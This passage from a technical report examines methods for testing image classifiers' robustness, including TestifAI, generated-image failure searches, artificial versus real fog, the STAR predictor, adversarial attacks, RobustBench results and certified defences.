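The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test them all. With 25 transformations at five strengths each, there are 25 × 5 = 125 tests of a single transformation. There are 300 ways to choose two of the 25 and 25 ways to set their strengths, which makes 7,500 pairs. For three at a time, the number is 287,500. Running just the pairs on 30,000 images takes 225 million runs of the model. STAR also chooses from a pool of transformations, so its number of possible tests grows in the same way. The order can matter too, since blurring smooths out noise only if the noise was added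 first. Counting both orders doubles the number of pairs to 15,000.

Testers of ordinary software use covering arrays to reduce the number of tests. A covering array is a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. It saves work by varying many settings in each test, which is harder with images because a photograph with 15 transformations applied at once may show nothing recognisable.

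Arif and colleagues instead built a framework, TestifAI, that measures the effects of single transformations and pairs, then predicts the effects of larger combinations. Their basic measure is the share of images that the model labels correctly under a given combination of transformation strengths. If the effects were independent, testers could multiply these shares. A model that labels 90 percent of images correctly after scaling, 80 percent after a change of contrast and 70 percent after blur would then label 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, correctly after all three.

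Multiplying the accuracies for two transformations can easily give the wrong accuracy for the pair. If a model gets 90 percent of unaltered images right and neither transformation affects it, the product is 81 percent, but the true figure is still 90. Errors can also overlap, because an image that is hard to recognise when blurred may also be hard to recognise in low contrast. TestifAI therefore trains a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, on the measured tests. The forest predicts how likely the model is to be right at each combination of strengths. To save more work, TestifAI runs each measured test in batches of 100 images and stops when the score settles.

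Arif and colleagues checked TestifAI's predictions on four image tasks (handwritten digits, small photographs, driving scenes and traffic signs) and one language task (pairs of questions). Three transformations, each either absent or at one of five strengths, give 216 combinations. TestifAI measured the 91 with at most two transformations and predicted the other 125. The researchers then ran all 216 to find the true scores. More than 90 percent of the estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true scores, although this includes the combinations that TestifAI had measured. The researchers reported an error below 7 percent for whole groups of combinations. But where all three transformations were at strength 3 or above, so that every score was a prediction, the error reached about 11 points on the worst task.

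Skipping the 125 combinations saved 58 percent of the model runs. Stopping early raised the saving to between 62 and 83 percent on the image tasks and made no difference on the language task. The method also worked with four transformations, where single transformations and pairs make up only 13 percent of the 1,296 combinations. With 25 transformations, testers would still have to measure all 7,500 pairs. The predictions can fail when three transformations interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair. Arif and colleagues suggest measuring some triples when testers suspect this.

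Predictions with an error of several percentage points are acceptable for finding weak spots, but they cannot show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, because the error is hundreds of times larger than that rate.

Combining transformations can also make the object in an image unrecognizable. TestifAI leaves the choice of realistic combinations to its users, but it can estimate image quality with a measure called Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of the altered images with those of the originals. In the driving scenes, the researchers generally considered images valid up to a distance of about 0.06. Among the small photographs, some images with a larger distance were easier to identify than others with a smaller one. Someone therefore still has to look at a sample of the images before counting the errors against the model.

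### Searching for rare failures with generated images

Blur and fog change how a scene looks without changing what is in it. Text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written descriptions, can create scenes with different content, such as an orange minivan in front of a snowy forest instead of a white one on a motorway.

Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion to search for groups of images on which a classifier keeps making the same mistake. According to ICCV Daily (2023), a computer vision conference's newspaper, their method generates images that fit a description of the operating conditions and runs the classifier on them. One such group showed small orange minivans from behind, in front of snowy forests. VGG16, an older network, labelled 25 percent of these images as snowplows, while the newer ConvNeXt-B classified 99 percent of the same images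 correctly.

A held-out test would probably have missed this. If one image in 100,000 shows such a minivan, there is a 74 percent chance that a random set of 30,000 images contains none. Even if the classifier misclassified a quarter of these images, its overall failure rate would rise by only 2.5 errors per million images. But the errors are systematic, so the owner of an orange minivan in a snowy region would encounter them repeatedly.

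Searching many groups also produces false discoveries. Suppose a model errs on 5 percent of images in every group, and a tester generates 20 images for each of 1,000 groups. By chance alone, two or three groups will have an error rate of 25 percent or more. Before reporting a weakness, the tester should generate new images of the suspect group and test again. Even then, the result gives only the error rate within the group, not how often the camera will capture images from that group.

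Text-to-image models also do not always follow the description. If the description calls for an orange minivan but the picture shows a snowplow, the test wrongly counts the label "snowplow" as an error. Thousands of images are too many to check by hand, so Metzen's team refined the descriptions and used additional classifiers to check the results. However, a checking classifier that also mistakes orange minivans for snowplows would discard the images that reveal the problem.

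Liao and Chen had a similar problem when they tested whether classifiers depend on the background. The generative model they tried added fish to the sea and an insect to a flower, and both were classes their classifiers had learned to recognise. It could also take hours to produce one image. They instead cut out the object and pasted it onto real photographs that contained none of the target classes. To keep the scenes plausible, they recorded which things tend to appear together in photographs and chose backgrounds related to the original to different degrees. A picture with sky and trees might get a garden or a field road, and then something less closely related. The pasted images look less natural than generated ones, but the testers know what is in them.

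Generated images may also be too clean. In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, the accuracy of a ResNet50 model trained on generated images fell from 43 percent on clean images to 7 percent on images with artificial snow. The paper's explanation is that real photographs contain some noise and blur, which generated ones lack. If so, a model may do better on generated test images than on photographs of the same scenes taken from a vibrating drone.

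### Whether artificial fog predicts failures in real fog

All of these tests use artificial images to learn about real conditions. Agnihotri and colleagues checked how well this works for networks that assign a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel of a road scene. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and tested each on artificially corrupted Cityscapes images and on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. They calculated the correlation between the networks' scores on the artificial and real images. A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly. The last column below gives the square of the correlation, which is the share of the differences between networks' real-image scores that the artificial test accounts for.

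| Artificial test | Real condition | Correlation | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All | 0.759 | 58% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 75% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 46% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 12% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 7% |

Artificial snow predicted the ranking in real snow well, although it does not look much like real snow. Artificial fog predicted the ranking in real fog poorly, and artificial frost predicted it better. The result for night is less surprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter rather than darker.

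Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the average that artificial corruptions can stand in for real ones when comparing networks, and even that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather. This goes too far for safety decisions, because a correlation describes which networks do better than others, not how often any of them fails. If every network lost 5 points in artificial fog and 40 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial test would dangerously understate how often the networks fail in real fog.

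Part of the correlation may also arise because better networks tend to do better on every kind of image. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) removed this influence by comparing effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on changed images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. By this measure, some artificial changes were more informative than others, but none correlated highly with all the natural changes in the study. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise concludes that the choice of corruptions matters a lot. It cites earlier findings that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur well, and that the usual artificial corruptions can fail to predict robustness to natural ones. The evidence for testing with artificial blur is therefore considerably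 better than the evidence for testing with artificial fog.

Fog may be difficult partly because of the way it is simulated. In an experiment described in *SynFog* (2024), researchers filled a chamber with fog, measured its density with a laser and photographed a card of 24 colour patches. They then built a virtual copy of the chamber and compared the simulated colours with the real ones. A detailed simulation of light and camera reproduced how the real colours changed as the fog thickened, but the atmospheric scattering model did not.

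Training experiments support the same suspicion. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), a detector trained on driving scenes with artificial fog did about as well in real fog as one trained on the clear originals. The artificial fog should have helped if the network responded to it as it does to real fog. The study suggests that errors in estimating distance and flaws in the simulation may explain the lack of improvement. This evidence is indirect, because an image can be useless for training and still reveal a weakness in a test.

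Makers of test software make more modest claims about artificial fog. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), a set of programs for altering test images, has a haze function that uses distances and an estimate of the sky's colour. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* states that it does not attempt full atmospheric physics and recommends it for early screening. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, a tutorial for the same toolkit, RichardWebster and Veenhuis call field data the gold standard and use artificial tests to find where a model is most fragile. If the drone's classifier did much worse in artificial fog, testers would have good reason to fly on foggy mornings and photograph vehicles whose type they know. They would still need some of those flights if it did not, because artificial fog has so far been a poor guide to real fog.

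## STAR: predicting which tests a classifier will fail

Altering images makes tests easy to create, but testers still have to run them. With 25 transformations, 400 of the drone's photographs become 10,000 tests. If the classifier passes 98 percent of these, most of the computing time is spent on tests that reveal no weakness. To reduce this waste, the STAR tool trains a second neural network to predict which transformations will change the classifier's label for a given photograph, so that testers can run those tests first.

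### Who built STAR and who paid for it

The fullest description of STAR is a US patent application, *Systematic Testing of AI Image Recognition* (2024). The applicant filed a provisional version on 8 September 2022 and the full application a year later, and the patent office published it on 14 March 2024 as US 2024/0087300. The office routinely publishes applications 18 months after the first filing, so publication does not mean that an examiner accepted the claims or that anyone checked how well the tool works.

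Fraunhofer USA (2023), an applied research organisation affiliated with Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, attributes STAR to scientists at its Mid-Atlantic centre in College Park, Maryland. The US Navy probably paid for some of the work. SAM Daily's *Award Notice for Fraunhofer USA, Inc. "STAR"* (2022) records a contract worth $813,625 from the Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, dated 11 August 2022, four weeks before the provisional filing. HigherGov's copy of the *Award Notice for Fraunhofer USA, Inc. "STAR"* (2022) places the contracting office within the command that buys the Navy's aircraft. The notice doesn't describe the work, so the link depends on the name, recipient and date. It does say that the Navy agreed to reimburse costs because it could not specify the result or estimate the effort with any certainty.

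The patent application lists no funder. US rules require contractors to declare federal support for an invention made under a government contract, so the inventors may have devised the method before the Navy began funding the work.

None of these documents connects STAR with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds much of the US military's long-range research. Project descriptions that Fraunhofer USA published in 2024 mention DARPA, but as the funder of work on diamond membranes for semiconductors. DARPA could still have supported STAR, but nothing in these documents suggests that it did.

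A second Navy project is also called STAR, short for System for Threat Analysis and Response. Aptima's *‘STAR’ leverages large language models to defend current and future Navy autonomous aerial systems* (2025) describes a tool that the US company is building with PatchPlus Consulting to find security weaknesses in autonomous aircraft. One program, driven by a language model, collects known attacks and defences. Another writes attack scenarios with code templates, and a third turns the results into a report. Aptima's tool deals with attacks on a whole autonomous system, whereas Fraunhofer's STAR tests how an image classifier responds to altered images.

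### How STAR records a test result

A tester gives STAR the model, some images typical of its intended use, a choice of transformations and a threshold for acceptable robustness. STAR alters the images, runs the model and compares the labels. It needs the model's outputs but not its weights or training data. This suits military buyers, who often test software that another organisation has written. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) points out that many test methods from research do not fit US defence programmes because the developers are separate from the government bodies involved.

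The patent application's pool of transformations includes simple ones that rotate, shift or enlarge the whole image, compress it or add noise. Others use generative networks to change the weather or season, turn day into night, move or remove an object, or put glasses on a face. These networks can be trained on separate collections of images, such as summer and winter photographs, without before-and-after pairs of the same scene. The pool also includes adversarial alterations. The attacks listed normally require access to the model's weights, so a tester without them would have to compute the alterations on a substitute model.

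STAR stores the results for each photograph as a robustness vector, a list with one entry per transformation. An entry is 1 if the label survived the transformation and 0 if it changed. Here are two invented photographs from the drone, one of a truck and one of a tank:

| Image | Label for the truck | Entry | Label for the tank | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | truck | | truck | |
| Rotated | truck | 1 | truck | 1 |
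| Blurred | truck | 1 | truck | 1 |
| Foggy | tank | 0 | tank | 0 |
| Tree added | truck | 1 | truck | 1 |

Both photographs get the vector (1, 1, 0, 1), but the classifier is right on four of the five images of the truck and only one of the five images of the tank. The tank's one correct label scores 0 because STAR compares each new label with the classifier's own label for the original photograph, and so measures consistency rather than correctness.

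Fraunhofer USA presents testing without correct labels as STAR's most notable feature, and it is useful for finding weak spots in unlabelled footage. For a safety decision, testers should first check that the classifier labels the original photograph correctly. The patent application allows for this, since STAR can also test a model on unaltered images with known labels. Testers should then use the robustness vector only for photographs that the classifier labelled correctly.

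### What the vector leaves out

STAR has the same weakness with objects outside the model's classes. Suppose the drone photographs a combine harvester and the classifier outputs "truck" for the original and all the altered copies. STAR would record a perfect vector, although every output is wrong. The patent application describes no test in which the correct output is no label, so a good STAR result isn't evidence that the classifier can reject confusers. Testers could add such images, but they would have to change the scoring rule to give a 1 only when the model outputs no target label.

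A single entry for fog also does not record how thick the fog was. Testers could give each of five strengths its own entry, which would lengthen a vector of 25 entries to 125. The application allows values between 0 and 1 but does not define how to calculate them. If 0.6 meant that the label stayed the same at three of the five strengths, the value would not show which three.

The vector also does not cover combinations of transformations. Adding every pair and every set of three would lengthen it from 25 entries to 2,625, even with a single strength for each transformation. The predictor would have to learn all of them from examples, and producing those examples would require running the model.

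### The network that predicts the vector

Filling in a 25-entry vector takes 26 runs of the classifier, one on the original image and 25 on altered copies. STAR does this for a limited number of images, then trains a second network to predict the vector from an image alone. This can work if the photographs on which the classifier fails a test have something visible in common. For example, light fog may hide a small truck in deep shade but leave a large one on pale gravel easy to recognise.

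Training has two stages. The first trains an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder reduces an image to a shorter list of numbers, called features, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt image resemble the original. This stage requires neither labels nor runs of the classifier, so it can use many images. In the second stage, STAR discards the decoder and attaches new layers to the encoder. These layers learn to turn the features into a predicted vector.

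In the patent application's example network, each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The encoder halves the width and height twice, leaving a grid of 8 by 8 points, and its last layer produces 16 values for each point, or 1,024 features in total. Four further layers, with 1,024, 256, 64 and 25 outputs, turn these features into one number per transformation.

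Each of the 25 outputs is a score $p_t$ between 0 and 1 that the label will survive transformation $t$. If $R_t$ is the actual entry in the vector, training reduces the binary cross-entropy, here averaged over the transformations:

$$L = -\frac{1}{25}\sum_{t=1}^{25}\left[R_t \ln p_t + (1-R_t)\ln(1-p_t)\right]$$

Confident mistakes add the most to the sum. For example, if fog changed the label, so that $R_t = 0$, a prediction of 0.9 adds $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30, while a prediction of 0.2 adds only 0.22.

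The example network has about 1.96 million adjustable weights. Its encoder learns from 30,000 images and its predictor from 10,000. Both sets contain originals and altered copies spread over five classes. If each of the 10,000 images has a full vector of 25 ones and zeros, the predictor learns from 250,000 values. Based on the layer sizes, the last four layers have about 1.33 million weights, more than five for each of those values. A network that large can memorise much of its training data, so testers have to measure its accuracy on images it has not seen, preferably from different flights.

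The application proposes two ways to reduce the number of vectors needed. The predictor starts from an encoder that has learned general features from unlabelled images. Testers can also begin with a small set of vectors and add more only for the classes on which the predictor does badly, which is called active learning.

All of this work applies to one version of one classifier. After retraining, the classifier may easily recognize a truck it used to miss in fog, but have trouble with another that used to be easy. Testers can keep the encoder, since it describes images and not the classifier, but they need new vectors to check whether the predictor still works.

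### What the predictor saves and what it misses

In a hypothetical case, a classifier would fail 200 of 10,000 tests. The predictor has a sensitivity of 90 percent, meaning it flags 90 percent of the failures, and a specificity of 95 percent, meaning it leaves 95 percent of the passes unflagged.

| | Classifier would fail | Classifier would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the predictor | 180 | 490 | 670 |
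| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Testers who run only the 670 flagged tests find 180 failures, while a random choice of 670 tests would find about 13. The flagging is therefore very useful to developers who want examples of what goes wrong, even though nearly three quarters of the flagged tests pass.

Fully testing 25 transformations on the next 10,000 photographs would take 260,000 runs of the classifier. If the predictor flagged the same 6.7 percent, testers would need fewer than 37,000 runs in total, with about 16,750 on altered images, at most 10,000 on originals and 10,000 of the predictor. They would also avoid creating the skipped images, which may matter more when a generative network has to add the snow. But the saving applies only to photographs beyond the 10,000 that supplied the training vectors, because the classifier had to run on all the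 altered copies of those.

STAR makes this saving when testers consult the predictor first, run a small sample to check its predictions, and only then decide whether to run a large test. The patent application describes this workflow, but the testing method it formally claims does not make the saving, because the classifier runs on every altered image before the predictor produces its score.

As with the emergency brake, overall accuracy is a poor way to judge the predictor. Its accuracy in the table is 94.9 percent, but always predicting a pass would reach 98 percent. It is fairer to compare the predictor with a simple rule that selects tests by transformation. Suppose all 200 failures came from fog, which accounts for 400 of the tests. Running only the fog tests would then find every failure, with fewer runs than the predictor needs and no second network. The predictor is worth using only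 if it can predict which photographs will fail under a given transformation, as well as which transformations cause the most failures.

Testers also have to choose the score below which they will run a test. The application suggests finding the threshold that gives the best sensitivity and specificity, commonly done by maximising their sum. Suppose another threshold gives a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 80 percent. Its sum is 178, lower than the 185 in the table, so testers following this rule would reject it. Yet with this threshold they would miss 4 failures instead of 20, while running 2,156 tests instead of 670. It is the better choice when a missed failure could kill someone and a test takes a fraction of a second.

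### From predicted failures to a failure rate

Testers cannot get the classifier's true failure rate directly from the flagged tests. The 180 failures they found are 27 percent of the 670 tests they ran, far above the true rate of 2 percent. Dividing by all 10,000 tests instead gives 1.8 percent, which is slightly too low because it leaves out the 20 missed failures.

Running a random sample of the unflagged tests fixes this. Suppose the testers run all 670 flagged tests and 1,000 of the other 9,330, and 2 of the 1,000 fail. That rate suggests about 19 missed failures among the 9,330, so the estimated total is 199, or 1.99 percent. The estimate is valid even if the predictor is poor, because the sample was random and the testers ran the classifier on it.

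Used this way, a good predictor makes the estimate more precise. If 1,670 tests were chosen entirely at random, the standard error, a measure of typical random error, would be about 0.31 percentage points. Running all the flagged tests and a random sample of the rest reduces it to about 0.13, because only the unflagged tests are sampled and few of them fail. The estimate applies only to these 10,000 tests, not to real use.

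Testers can't skip any tests when the claim is strict enough. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these tests fail, they have to show that none does. Finding no failures in a sample of 1,000 unflagged tests would not be enough. If 20 of the 9,330 unflagged tests would fail, there is about a 10 percent chance that the sample contains none of them.

To rely on the predictor's sensitivity instead, testers would have to measure that too. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that the predictor misses fewer than 1 percent of failures takes about 300 independent known failures, all of which it must flag. Better classifiers make this harder because they fail less often. A classifier good enough for a safety function might not fail 300 times in a million tests.

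According to the application, testers can adjust their objectives after seeing the predicted results. This is harmless while developers are looking for weak spots, but in a safety assessment it would let testers lower the required robustness until the model passes. An assessor should therefore have the threshold fixed before anyone consults the predictor.

### Reading the "deer" and "frog" rows

A list of 25 results for each of thousands of images is too long to read, so STAR groups similar images using k-means clustering on the 1,024 features. The method starts with $k$ centres, assigns every image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To choose $k$, STAR adds up the squared distances from the images to their centres. Adding groups makes this sum smaller, so STAR stops when another group would reduce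 it only slightly. The application gives ten groups as an example.

Its sample report has one row per group and a column of ones and zeros for each of the 25 transformations. Other columns give the most common class, its share of the group and the group's share of all the images. In group 5, where the most common class is "deer", the model is robust on average to every transformation except the first. In group 8, where it is "frog", the model is robust only to the first. Both animals are classes in CIFAR-10, a data set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, so the example may come from there.

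An overall score would hide the fact that the model fails on deer under only one transformation but on frogs under almost all of them. If the two groups were the same size and the only ones in the test, the model would be robust in 25 of 50 combinations of group and transformation, or 50 percent. Developers could address the deer failure by adding training images with the first transformation. For frogs, they would need to examine the class itself, because the model may barely recognise frogs even in the original images.

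Rows of ones and zeros also discard information. The application does not define the average a group needs to earn a 1. If it were one half, a group in which 55 percent of the labels survived fog would look the same as one in which all of them did. A "deer" group can also contain other animals, so the report lists the majority's share. A developer should treat each row as a suggestion for where to test next, and the application recommends adding test cases to confirm or reject the patterns.

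### Whether the altered images are fair tests

STAR copies the label of an original image to its altered versions, even if a transformation has ruined the image or removed the ship from a photograph labelled "ship". The patent application relies largely on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to catch bad images. This measure runs two sets of images through a network called Inception and compares the statistics of the features it produces. With a single feature, the distance would be

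$$\text{FID} = (\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2 + (\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages in the two sets and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ the standard deviations, which measure spread. The full version uses 2,048 features and takes into account how they vary together.

The formula shows why FID cannot be used to judge a single image. A single image has no spread, and in a large set a few ruined images hardly affect the average. Suppose a feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in 1,000 original photographs. A transformation leaves 990 of them unchanged and makes the other 10 unrecognisable, giving each a feature value of 20. The average rises to 10.1, the standard deviation rises to about 2.22, and the distance is about 0.06. Another transformation makes every photograph slightly brighter and raises the feature by 0.5. The photographs are no harder to recognise,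 but the distance is 0.25, about four times as large.

A filter based on FID could therefore reject the harmless set and accept the one with ten worthless tests. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, ten false failures in 1,000 images would far outnumber the real ones. Filtering can also make a test too easy. Thick fog changes every photograph a great deal, so a strict limit may discard the conditions in which the drone most needs testing. The application describes using FID to compare a new image with its original, but that comparison requires a measure that works on pairs, or a person who looks at a sample. STAR's dashboard can display the original and altered images, so a person could check them there.

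### How much evidence there is that STAR works

The patent application calls STAR's predictions "very accurate" but reports no sensitivity, specificity or other measured result for the predictor. An anniversary brochure from Fraunhofer USA describes tools that find the causes of classification errors and recommend improvements, but it also gives no results. In 2023 Fraunhofer USA still listed measures of how well the testing process works among its plans.

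The application's most specific performance claim is that STAR could create millions of test cases in less than 120 minutes by running computations in parallel, and detect a large number of defects. Two million tests in that time would be about 280 a second, which is plausible for small images and simple transformations. But the application does not specify the hardware, the image size or the number of defects. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many pixels as one of 32 by 32, and generating a realistic winter scene takes far longer than rotating an image. Two million tests could also come from applying 25 transformations to each of only 80,000 photographs, which would provide much less evidence than two million independent images.

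TestifAI, the framework that predicts accuracy under combined transformations, is better validated than STAR, because Arif and colleagues compared its estimates with the true scores. But TestifAI estimates only the share of images a model will label correctly, while STAR predicts the result for each photograph. STAR's task is harder, since a tool can estimate that a model will mislabel 30 percent of images in fog without identifying which ones. A validation of STAR would therefore have to count correct predictions test by test, as in the invented table.

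It should also compare STAR with cheaper ways of ranking tests. DeepGini, a method published in 2020, uses only the scores that a classifier already produces. With $p_i$ as the score for class $i$, it ranks images by

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

and puts the highest values first. The drone's photograph with scores of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 gets 0.12. A photograph with scores of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 gets 0.66, so testers would examine it much earlier. The method fails on confident mistakes, because a tank with a score of 0.99 for "truck" goes to the bottom of the list.

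DeepGini normally ranks images after the classifier has run on them, so it reduces labelling work but not the number of runs. Testers could adapt it to STAR's task by calculating the DeepGini value of each original photograph and multiplying it by each transformation's failure rate in a small trial. A photograph whose top two scores are close probably needs only a slight change to get a different label. This ranking doesn't require a second network or 10,000 training vectors. If it found about as many failures as STAR in the first 670 tests, there would be little reason to train STAR's predictor.

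## Worst-case tests: adversarial attacks and mathematical proofs

STAR and the corruption benchmarks cover only changes that testers chose in advance. In worst-case testing, testers set a limit on how much an image may change and check whether any change within that limit produces a wrong label. They can search for such a change with an attack, or try to prove that none exists.

### Why random changes miss the worst one

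Testers call the limit a perturbation budget and usually state it in one of two ways. An $\ell_\infty$ budget limits the change to each colour value separately. With black at 0 and white at 1, a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight grey levels, of which there are 255 between black and white. An $\ell_2$ budget limits the size of the whole change,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

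where $\delta_i$ is the change to value $i$. It allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them.

The drone's photograph of a truck had logits of 4 for truck and 1 for carrier, a lead of 3. If the photograph measures 224 by 224 pixels, it contains 150,528 colour values. Suppose that moving any one value by one grey level raises or lowers the lead by 0.0001. When every value moves one level in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the lead typically changes by $0.0001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.04. A random change would need to be 77 times that size to remove the lead. When someone chooses every direction to reduce the lead, the effects add up to about 15, and the label changes. Real networks are more complicated, but the example shows why a tester could run millions of randomly altered copies without finding an error that a search would find at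 once.

An attack on a network whose weights are known uses much the same calculation as training, but it changes the pixels to increase the error instead of changing the weights to reduce it. It makes these changes in small steps that stay within the budget. Other attacks use only the model's outputs and proceed by trial and error.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly after the attack. It is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a better attack may find errors this one missed. Averaging results over several attacks can hide the worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, cites a comparison in which robustness to the worst attack fell below random guessing even though average robustness improved.

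### What DARPA's GARD programme released

DARPA funded research on such attacks through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks. According to *GARD* (2022), a summary from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), the programme sought a theory of why models are vulnerable and defences that would work against broad categories of attack. It also planned to test those defences in realistic scenarios instead of relying on simple scores.

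DARPA (2021) announced the release of several tools from the GARD programme. Armory is a test platform that runs a defence against known attacks in set scenarios, which researchers can alter and repeat. Many of its attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that IBM started before GARD. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said of ART in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme "made it better". The defence test tool HEART later built on ART.

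The APRICOT data set covers adversarial patches, patterns that an attacker can print and place in a scene to mislead an object detector. A patch has to work from different distances and angles, so it is a more realistic threat than a change to individual pixel values. GARD also released a set of defences from Google Research known to be broken, so that researchers could practise finding the faults.

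Neither DARPA's announcement nor DOT&E's summary reports how well any GARD defence performed. They show that the programme gave researchers better ways to test defences, but not that it produced the broad defences it was meant to develop.

### How defences passed weak attacks

A defence can stop an attack without making the model more robust. RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, tests models on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. An early version listed four defences, two of them presented at major conferences, that labelled 89 to 94 percent of unaltered images correctly but at most 1.35 percent after a strong attack. An undefended network scored zero, so these defences added almost no robustness.

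Many failed defences block the attack's calculation of whether slightly raising a pixel value will increase or reduce the error. If a defence rounds the values, for example, a slight change usually has no effect, so the calculation gives the attacker no direction to follow. The damaging changes still exist, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation to work out the direction. Researchers call an attack designed for a particular defence adaptive.

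In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) applied a similar operation to the features inside a network. Their method replaces any feature within a set threshold of its average with that average. With an average of 10 and a threshold of 1, for example, 9.3 and 10.8 both become 10. They added the step only after training, because training cannot adjust a network through a step that ignores small changes. Under a standard attack, the method appeared to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71 to 75.28 percent.

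This step causes the same difficulty for a gradient-based attack as it does for training. When testers used an approximation to get past it, robust accuracy fell to 73.10 percent, the figure RobustBench now lists. That is slightly below the original model's score, so the apparent gain disappeared. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the uncorrected 75.28 percent as the best result.

The standard attack was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run without manual adjustment. The paper *RobustBench* reports that, in a large study, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original publications had reported for almost all the defences. Researchers can now compare models under the same attack and budget, rather than under whatever attack each developer chose. Designing an adaptive attack for every model would take too long, so RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an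 optimisation for each image, and invites outsiders to attack the rest. Its leaderboard shows each model's AutoAttack score next to the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

Attacks need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which runs many attacks on the same models with the same computing limits. For each attack, it plots the model's accuracy against the size of the change to the image, then measures how far the curve lies above the best result from any attack. Some of the differences between attacks come from the software. AttackBench keeps the most damaging change an attack finds, but many libraries keep only the last one, which can make a model look more robust than it is.

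### The robustness of the best models

Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted best. Developers attack their own training images and teach the model to label the altered versions correctly. These are RobustBench's results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.00% |
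| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) present the last model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and call the problem "still unsolved". The model mislabels about 26 percent of the images under attack, too many even for SIL 1. The error rate may be higher on new photographs. The model's developers added 300 million artificial images to the training set, and Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether such images resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the scores.

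On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) raised the record by 11.4 points, to about 71 percent, by training a very large network on about a billion images. Wu, Huang and colleagues reached 71.54 percent in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025). Smaller models do much worse. One in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) correctly classified 79.1 percent of 1,000 clean images and 53.1 percent after AutoAttack.

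Robust models also make more mistakes when nobody attacks them. Bunzel compared 186 of them with ordinary networks. Where an ordinary network of the same or a similar design was available, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in the comparison misclassifies 0.5 percent of clean images, while the most robust model misclassifies more than 6 percent. Part of that difference comes from the networks' designs, but it still matters to a developer who needs few errors in normal use.

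### Proving that no small change can alter the label

Attacks can find failures within a budget, but ruling them out requires a proof. One method computes the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a - b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The next layer's ranges are computed from these. If the lowest possible logit for "truck" is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no change within the budget can alter the label.

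The ranges are often too wide. If a later unit subtracts two values that always rise and fall together, the difference barely changes, but the method treats the two as independent and computes a much wider range for it. This error grows from layer to layer, so the method can fail to prove anything about a large network that is robust.

Developers can instead build a network whose outputs cannot change much when the image changes slightly. Suppose the list of logits never changes by more than the image does, with both changes measured in $\ell_2$. Then a lead of $m$ between two classes cannot disappear until the image changes by at least $m/\sqrt{2}$. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this idea to a vision transformer, a type of network widely used for images, and tests it on small photographs with a budget of 36/255. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, that budget is about two thirds of a grey level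 per value. The paper reports that other networks with such proofs still do better.

Randomised smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published a tight proof in 2019, works with networks of any design. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each one, runs the classifier on all of them and outputs the most common label. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the label cannot change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

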